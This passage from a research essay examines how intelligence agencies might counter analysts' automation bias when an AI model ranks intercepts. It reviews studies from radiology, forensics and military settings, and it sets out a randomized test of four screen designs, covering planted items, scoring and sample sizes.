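Unlike a technique, an interface can stop analysts from skipping a step. But an analyst can still defeat the step by entering any answer just to reveal the score. An agency could detect this by measuring the time between opening an item and recording a first verdict. If many analysts record a verdict five seconds after opening an intercept that takes three minutes to read, they have in effect dropped the design, even though managers still see it on every screen.

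### Do organizations usually drop these designs?

"Dropped" can mean that an organization stopped using a design, that it never introduced one, or that individuals quietly ignore it. The documented cases differ in which of these happened.

| Design | What happened |
|---|---|
| Unaided reading before CAD, mammography | The FDA approved CAD for use after an unaided reading in 1998 and concurrent software in 2017; about 90% of surveyed US sites used CAD in 2011 |
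| Unaided reading before CAD, lung scans | Never in universal use |
| Decoys in FBI blind verification | The FBI promised them in 2006 but never used them routinely |
| Hidden scores and shuffled fingerprint lists | The Dutch police considered them but had not introduced them |
| Two readers for each mammogram, Europe | Still in the European guidelines in 2012 |
| Structured techniques, one US intelligence agency | One in three analysts never used them |

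These cases don't show that organizations usually abandon such designs. Mammography is the closest example, but the record shows only that regulators allowed an alternative, not how many hospitals changed their practice. In the other failures, organizations mostly didn't adopt the design in the first place. The cases also don't show that the designs usually last, because an agency that switches off a judge-first screen has little reason to publish the fact. To estimate how often organizations drop these designs, a researcher would have to list organizations that introduced one and check whether they still used it some years later.

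The reasons are often guesses as well. *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers*, a study from a British lung screening trial, suggests that radiologists hesitate to use CAD because they have to read each scan twice. That is plausible and fits the time measurements, but it isn't based on asking radiologists who rejected the software.

Double reading in breast screening is an expensive design that has survived. Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012), in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, found too little evidence to support replacing two independent readers with one reader and CAD. A British cost study, *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography* (2011), cites evidence that double reading is cost-effective. In its model, replacing the second reader with CAD raised costs because the equipment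 and extra follow-up examinations cost more than the saved reading time was worth.

Cost doesn't fully explain why these designs are dropped. In the English screening records that Cooper and colleagues analyzed, every woman had a second reader, but for about two-thirds of the women that reader could see the first reader's verdict. The centers that showed the verdict were already paying for a second reading, and hiding the verdict takes far less labor than that. Some may have thought that a second reader works better when they can see a colleague's opinion.

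### When delay causes the miss

Managers who resist these designs have a serious argument, because a correct warning can still come too late. All 1,000 intercepts in the invented batch arrive together, which hides this problem. In practice, new ones arrive while the analyst works, so a small increase in reading time can create a long backlog.

A standard model of waiting lines shows how. It assumes that items arrive at random, that reading times vary widely and that the analyst takes items in order of arrival:

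$$\text{average hours from arrival to verdict} = \frac{1}{\text{items she can read per hour} - \text{items arriving per hour}}$$

Suppose 16 intercepts arrive each hour. With the ordinary screen, she takes 3 minutes to read each one, so she can read 20 an hour, and an intercept gets its verdict an average of 15 minutes after it arrives. With the judge-first screen, she takes 3.5 minutes and can read about 17 an hour. The average rises to 53 minutes, so an extra 30 seconds of reading adds 38 minutes of delay. If 18 intercepts arrived each hour, she could just keep up using the ordinary screen, but with the judge-first screen the backlog would grow without limit.

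Top-ranked intercepts are delayed less if she reads them first, which is a good reason not to shuffle a live queue across its whole range. The argument is also weaker for an analyst with time to spare. If only 8 intercepts arrive each hour, the same 30 seconds raise the average delay from 5 minutes to less than 7.

Managers can see the backlog every morning, but a threat that an anchored analyst wrongly dismissed may come to light months later or not at all. An agency that records only throughput will therefore overestimate the case for dropping a judge-first screen. An agency that has never measured its analysts' errors also lacks the evidence to answer a manager who says the extra step achieves nothing.

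### Using the designs only part of the time

Asking for a first judgment on only some intercepts takes less time. If the software asks on one in five, chosen at random, the analyst covers 96 intercepts instead of 100 and loses about 0.3 relevant ones. But only that fifth can benefit, so the improvement needed per intercept to make up for the lost time is about the same as with full use.

Hiding scores at random is therefore mainly a way to measure how they affect verdicts. An agency could hide the scores on randomly chosen days and compare the verdicts with those from ordinary days. Doing this one day in ten would lose an average of about 0.12 relevant intercepts per batch. Analysts would know when the scores were hidden and might take more care on those days, so choosing individual items at random gives a fairer comparison. The Houston firearms laboratory uses a similar principle with one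 blind case a month, though that rate gives an agency very little data.

To improve verdicts with less effort, the agency has to choose well which items get these defenses. Buçinca and colleagues propose, but didn't test, software that uses the AI's uncertainty and the person's motivation to interrupt people only in the small fraction of cases where an interruption is likely to improve the decision. Such software would also have to predict when a person is about to follow a wrong recommendation, and an agency that could predict this reliably could use the same information to correct the ranking.

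A simpler rule is to hide the score only when it is close to a cutoff. Some indirect evidence for this comes from Fogliato and colleagues' study, where the AI's flag seemed to sway radiologists even on findings close to its cutoff. The flag adds almost no information there, so reviewers lose little when it is hidden. In the invented batch, a judge-first step for ranks 41 to 60 would take only 10 minutes.

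In the closest experiment on uncertain cases, Rastogi and colleagues gave workers more time when the AI's confidence was low. Workers could still see the AI's prediction, so the modest benefit is better evidence for putting effort into uncertain items than for hiding their scores.

A borderline rule can't help with the model's confident mistakes, such as a harmless intercept at rank 3 or a real threat at rank 600. For the harmless one, the agency could use the judge-first screen for the whole top 50, which would add 25 minutes. The analyst will see the threat at rank 600 only if the software samples from the bottom of the list.

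A button that reveals the score on request may add the least work, because users don't have to answer twice. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, the button's results did not differ significantly from those of the judge-first design, but the comparison was too small to show that the two are equivalent. Workers in the experiment used the button for only a few minutes. An analyst who handles 100 intercepts a day might soon click it before she starts reading, so the software should record when she clicks.

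## Do the results carry over to intelligence work, and how could an agency test them?

The experiments closest to intelligence work tested how people weigh a series of reports, whether a structured method helps them, or how they respond to an AI's advice. None gave intelligence analysts a queue ranked by a model. An agency therefore has to judge which findings from other fields apply to its analysts, and then test those findings.

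### Experiments on intelligence tasks

Analysts can anchor on their own early conclusions even without a machine. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) describes a 1989 experiment by Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner with US Army tactical intelligence analysts. Working in pairs, the analysts read a battlefield scenario, chose the most likely of three routes for an enemy attack and stated their confidence. They then received three rounds of 15 reports. In each round, three reports supported one of the two leading routes, three supported the other and nine were neutral.

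The evidence was so balanced that it gave the analysts little reason to become more confident, yet their confidence tended to rise whichever route they had chosen. They usually recognized when a report contradicted their view, but they gave such reports less weight and sometimes dismissed them as enemy deception.

Cheikes and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 24 employees of a large research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts. Participants read 60 pieces of evidence about a 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa, and half of them used the analysis of competing hypotheses. Participants without intelligence experience leaned heavily toward explanations they already favored unless they used the method. The correlation between their confidence in an explanation and their later ratings of the evidence for it was 0.77 without the method and 0.19 with it. Among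 the experienced analysts, the figures were 0.18 and 0.30, a difference that chance could explain. Each of the four groups had only five to seven people. Those using the method also rated each item as they read it, while the others rated everything at the end, so the timing may have contributed to the difference.

*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) tested the same method on 50 analysts in training at a UK intelligence organization. The analysts had to work out which of four tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 facts about him and each tribe's share of the population. Nine of the 25 analysts who used the method chose the most probable tribe, compared with 8 of 24 who worked without it. Only 3 of the 25 who used the method took the population shares into account, compared with 13 of 25 in the other group. A tribe's population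 share plays the same role as prevalence in a triage queue, so a form that focuses analysts on individual pieces of evidence could make them neglect how rare relevant items are.

*Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) found no confirmation bias in most of its 62 Dutch military analysts. It also reports a layout experiment with 161 staff and students at a British university. Participants were less likely to show confirmation bias when they saw a table with hypotheses in rows and evidence in columns. The reverse layout, which the standard method prescribes, gave no such benefit. This suggests that a screen's layout can change people's reasoning even when the information stays the same.

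The order of the evidence matters too. In *The Anchoring Heuristic in Intelligence Integration*, Wickens, Ketels and colleagues (2010) simulated an intelligence task in which people received seven cues about an enemy threat in sequence. People gave the first few too much weight, although older information was more likely to be out of date. When the researchers stressed the age of the information in the instructions for a second experiment, people weighted the latest cues better but still anchored on the early ones. Warnings also had only a partial effect on the voters who used a biased search engine.

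#### Advice from an AI

*The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023), a monograph from the US National Intelligence University, reports an experiment in which analysts with experience of satellite imagery counted four-door sedans in four satellite images, with AI estimates on the screen. Of the 75 analysts who started, 47 finished. Some saw a single count, while others saw estimates from six models and statistics that indicated which model fitted best. The second group made fewer errors, 3.9 on average compared with 6.1 (p = .03), although the two groups relied on the AI to a similar extent. Seeing six estimates may have made analysts aware that the AI was uncertain, or choosing among them may have made analysts look more carefully.

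Nobody in the experiment counted cars without the AI, so the results don't show how much it changed the analysts' counts. But Hood had made the AI's errors random, so one could measure its influence directly by checking how much higher, if at all, the analysts' counts were when the AI's count happened to be too high.

In a second experiment, Hood asked 124 current and former business analysts and editors from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, to count errors in text. Of those who could choose between the simple and detailed displays, 89% finished the task, compared with 45% of those who had no choice. Letting analysts adjust parts of a new screen might keep more of them willing to use it. But so many people without a choice dropped out that comparing the two groups' accuracy isn't reliable.

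*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a judge-first experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets identified aircraft as friendly or hostile within 7 or 10 seconds, then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. A comparison group of 702 university-educated people aged 25 or younger, from nine countries, had done the same task three years earlier.

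Cadets changed their answers about half as often as the comparison group. The paper's text gives rates of 6.5% and 11.6%, while its tables give 14% and 23%. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, but the cadets were also much better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of the aircraft in practice rounds, compared with 52% in the other group. With only two possible answers, 52% is little better than guessing, so the comparison group had good reason to take advice.

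The cadets responded to information about the adviser's reliability. They changed 8.5% of their answers when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and 4.6% when they read that it was still being tested (p < .001). It made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a human. In this experiment, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, but in real work it could be informative. An agency that hides each item's score should therefore still tell its analysts how well the model has performed in tests.

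In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 30 people to work on the same 50 media articles with or without an AI tool. The group with the tool made probability estimates closer to those of experts. The experiment shows that assistance can help, but it only compared a tool with no tool, so an agency can't use it to determine which display works best.

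### Current tools and rules

Military triage software can present an assessment along with the item. According to Hood, the US program Project Maven analyzes drone video for objects from a set list. When the algorithm detects one, it flags the record, adds its assessment and passes both to a human analyst. The analyst knows the algorithm's assessment before she looks at the record, much like the volunteers who read "same person" beside a pair of faces.

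Speed is a large part of the appeal. According to Kahn and colleagues, the US military used a later product, the Maven Smart System, in its war against Iran to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. In earlier use, 20 people with the system matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. A commander who relies on that pace will want strong evidence before accepting a slower screen.

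Two international texts address automation bias, but neither passage on it requires a person to judge before seeing the machine's recommendation. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, calls on states to train personnel well enough to reduce the risk of the bias. A May 2025 draft from a United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" it. Training is a doubtful remedy, because the 2010 review of automation bias concluded that it doesn't prevent these errors. Logging verdicts before and after the score appears would at least help an agency detect them.

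The closest randomized test of a machine-ordered queue comes from computer security. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested a Microsoft product that prioritizes suspicious emails and explains its verdicts. Analysts who used it found up to 6.5 times as many true positives per minute as a control group, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. Bono, who works for Microsoft, attributes the gains to both the prioritization and the explanations.

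Prioritization can produce a gain of that size without changing anyone's judgment. In the invented batch, the model's top 100 contains seven times as many relevant intercepts as a random 100. Bono's result is a strong argument against shuffling a whole pool, but it doesn't show whether the order affects how people judge individual items.

### Where intelligence work differs

**Relevant items are rarer in threat work than in many of the experiments.** The closest matches are the first fingerprint experiment, where 3.3% of the comparisons were true matches, and the English screening trial, where fewer than 1% of the women had cancer. In the experiments with criminal cases and photographs of meals, participants had something to find or decide in every case. At least 10% of the documents that people judged in Jethani's experiment were relevant. The findings on judging first from laypeople and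 most of the findings on interleaving are therefore less likely to carry over to threat work than the screening results on blind review.

**Analysts get feedback late or never.** The workers in the student-prediction experiment and the credit raters both had chances to see how accurate the AI was. An analyst who dismisses an intercept may never find out whether it mattered, so she could trust or distrust the ranking for years without good reason. Experiments with quick feedback are therefore a poor guide to how much analysts would rely on a score.

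Missing feedback also creates a problem for the model. *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You* (2023) examines systems that select reports for intelligence analysts without a search query. If such a system learns from clicks, and analysts click whatever is at the top, their clicks reinforce the first ranking across a whole team. Analysts may also decide what intelligence the agency collects next, so the bias could affect which reports get written. The argument draws on commercial recommendation systems, not on a test with analysts. It gives an agency a reason to collect some verdicts that the ranking hasn't influenced, even if blind verdicts turn out to be no more accurate.

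**Some people are trying to fool the model.** Whether judging first improves accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong, and the earlier break-even estimates assume that its error rate is stable. An adversary who learns which messages rank low can raise the error rate on the messages an agency most wants to catch. Deception therefore weakens both the case against hiding scores and the case for blind tiebreaks. But hiding the score won't help when a message fools both the analyst and the model.

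The Army analysts' behavior also suggests a risk that someone who trusts a high score will read a harmless message and decide that the sender is hiding something. Reviewers in most other fields can't so easily explain away evidence that a score is wrong.

Analysts work to deadlines, and time pressure seemed to increase anchoring in both the student-prediction experiment and Rosbach and colleagues' test of pathology experts, though neither result is firm. Experiments without a time limit, such as the one with booklets of face pairs, may therefore understate how much a label sways a busy analyst. It is less clear whether results from limits of a few seconds apply to a shift that lasts hours.

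**Some intelligence items make sense only together.** An intercept about a delivery may look harmless until the analyst reads another about an address. By contrast, a radiologist can usually judge a mammogram on its own, and an examiner can decide whether two faces match without seeing other pairs. This difference weakens the evidence on shuffling most, because that evidence comes largely from items people can judge separately.

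In a sorted queue, the intercepts the model scored highest come first, so they can form the first impression that Wickens and colleagues found hard to dislodge. Shuffling gives the advantage of coming first to random intercepts rather than removing it, and may also break up a conversation whose order matters. An agency could instead shuffle whole conversations and keep the messages within each one in chronological order. On a judge-first screen, the analyst should be able to reopen a verdict when a later intercept changes the meaning of an earlier one, and the software should record this reason so that nobody mistakes the revision for deference to the score.

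### A test with four screens

An agency can separate the effects of score and position by testing all four combinations of two choices. The software either shows the scores from the start or hides them until the analyst has recorded a verdict, and it either sorts the queue or shuffles it within two bands of 50. It picks one of the four combinations at random at the start of each shift. The fingerprint experiments did not include the combination of hidden scores and a shuffled list.

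Every shift should last 300 minutes. An interface that slows analysts down will then leave more intercepts unread, and the agency should count a relevant intercept that nobody opened as a miss. The log should still separate these failures of effort from failures of judgment, in which the analyst read a relevant intercept and dismissed it. For each intercept, the software should record the model's rank, the position on screen, the time spent, and the first and final verdicts.

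#### Planting items

The agency can plant items from closed cases so that it knows the right answer for at least some intercepts. For example, it could replace eight irrelevant intercepts in each queue with relevant ones, four in the top 50 and four in the next 50. The software would choose at random which go in each group and give each a score that matches its rank, so the same intercept would rank high for some analysts and low for others. Any consistent difference in verdicts between the two positions must then come from the rank or score, because the text is identical.

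The number of relevant items planted in each half of the queue affects how useful the ranking is. With four added to each half, 28% of the top 50 items and 16% of the next 50 are relevant, so a high rank remains a good sign. If the agency planted ten in the lower half and none in the upper, the figures would be 20% and 28%, and analysts could learn to distrust a ranking that is normally useful. Even the balanced version raises overall prevalence from 14% to 22%, which could make analysts more or less alert, as with the fictional weapons in airport X-rays. The comparison between screens remains fair if every queue has the same number of planted items, but the miss rates may not match those in ordinary work.

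A difference in verdicts between high and low placements would show that placement influences analysts, but not necessarily that it leads them into error. Collins's objection to the student-prediction experiment also applies here, since an analyst may be reasonable to follow a model that is usually right. So the agency also needs to know whether each screen improves verdicts overall.

#### Scoring the verdicts

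*From Text to Trust* (2025) measures overreliance on the AI's wrong answers and underreliance on its right ones. If the agency treats the top 50 as the model's "yes" and the next 50 as its "no", the same division gives four rates:

| | Model ranked it in the top 50 | Model ranked it 51–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant intercept, analyst dismisses it | Rejects correct advice | Accepts wrong advice |
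| Irrelevant intercept, analyst escalates it | Accepts wrong advice | Rejects correct advice |

The agency should report the miss rate and the false alarm rate separately instead of adding up all the correct verdicts. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes a related argument for signal detection theory, because a recommendation can change how much evidence a person demands without changing overall performance. A screen that only makes analysts escalate more will lower the miss rate and raise the false alarm rate. A better screen improves d′, which measures how well analysts distinguish the two kinds of intercept.

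A panel has to decide which intercepts were relevant when they weren't planted for the test. Its members should not see the rank, the score or the analyst's verdict. Otherwise, their own judgments will be anchored too, and the agency will be using them to grade the analysts. The panel could judge every escalated intercept and a random sample of the dismissed ones.

### How many shifts it takes

Suppose analysts miss 30% of relevant intercepts with one screen, and the agency wants to detect a fall to 20% with another. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real, and accepts a 5% risk of a false positive if there is no difference. With $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the two miss rates and $\bar{p}$ for their average, each arm of the test needs this many relevant intercepts:

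$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 293$$

Two arms need 586. At 14 relevant intercepts a shift, the number in the invented queue without planted items, that takes about 42 shifts. Smaller improvements take far more:

| Fall in misses | Relevant intercepts per arm | Shifts for both arms |
|---|---|---|
| 30% to 20% | 293 | 42 |
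| 30% to 23% | 623 | 89 |
| 30% to 25% | 1,251 | 179 |

The middle row is the most useful for a judge-first screen, which in the earlier example had to improve recognition by 7 points just to make up for its extra time. The 10-point fall is optimistic because the veterinary radiologists' miss rates differed by only 1 point.

With four screens, every shift provides data for comparing both hidden with visible scores and shuffled with sorted lists. The same 42 shifts are therefore enough for both comparisons if hiding scores has the same effect whether the list is shuffled or sorted. The effect may differ, because a sorted list reveals much of the information in the hidden scores. To compare the fully defended screen directly with the ordinary one, the agency needs 21 shifts with each of the four screens, or 84 in all.

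Studying misses on low-ranked intercepts also requires a larger test. The invented queue has four relevant intercepts between ranks 51 and 100, so it would take about 147 shifts to collect 586 of them. The four planted intercepts double the number per queue and cut this to about 74 shifts. False alarms at the top are much easier to study because each queue has 36 irrelevant intercepts in the model's top 50.

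#### Why analysts can't be counted as separate coins

All these figures treat each verdict as independent. In practice, a careless analyst misses many intercepts and a careful one misses few, so 42 verdicts from one person hold less information than single verdicts from 42 people. If each analyst uses only one screen, the required number of intercepts grows by a factor known as the design effect:

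$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here m is the number of relevant intercepts each analyst judges, and ρ measures how alike one analyst's results are. A value of 0 means that analysts don't differ, and 1 means that each analyst either misses everything or misses nothing. With an average miss rate of 25%, a ρ of 0.05 corresponds to analysts whose own rates typically lie about 10 points above or below it. That is a guess, but a plausible one. For the fall from 30% to 20%, it gives:

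| Shifts per analyst | Relevant intercepts per analyst | Design effect | Analysts needed | Total shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 1.65 | 70 | 70 |
| 3 | 42 | 3.05 | 44 | 132 |
| 10 | 140 | 7.95 | 34 | 340 |

Extra shifts from the same analysts soon add little information. However many shifts each analyst works, the agency would need at least 15 analysts in each arm, or 30 in total, so a small unit can't run this version of the test alone.

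The agency could instead have every analyst use both screens, in random order, and compare each analyst's results on the two. This would largely cancel out differences in general ability, so 21 analysts working one shift with each screen might be enough. They would need to work more shifts if a screen helps some analysts much more than others.

Switching between screens can itself affect analysts' verdicts. Analysts who have seen many scores may learn to predict the hidden ones, as the credit raters' first estimates suggest. In Hood's two experiments, with 103 and 157 online workers, people who considered themselves novices accepted more of an AI's recommendations when the format switched between words and numbers after the practice round. The first result was only marginally significant (p = .07), but the second experiment showed the same pattern. Analysts should therefore practice with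 each screen before the agency starts counting their verdicts.

The analysis has to allow for repeated verdicts from the same person. It also has to group verdicts by planted intercept, because everyone will miss one that is very hard to recognize. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) handles repeated answers with a regression that groups them by participant. It found that each extra step of confidence in a first answer, on a five-point scale, was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's answer. A confidence rating takes an analyst a second or two and would help the agency see which verdicts are easiest to sway.

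#### The intercepts nobody sees

All four screens draw on the model's top 100, so an agency would learn nothing about the other 900 from this test. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) calls this kind of filtering the "triage trap" and distinguishes it from automation bias. A commander who gives too much weight to a highlighted building can at least look at the alternatives, but the software may have removed other options before she sees anything.

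An agency can measure this loss separately by having analysts read a random sample of the intercepts that the model left out. At the prevalence in the invented batch, they would have to read about 1,500 intercepts to find 10 relevant ones. This would take 75 hours, or 15 shifts, and would still give only a rough estimate of how many relevant intercepts the model leaves out.
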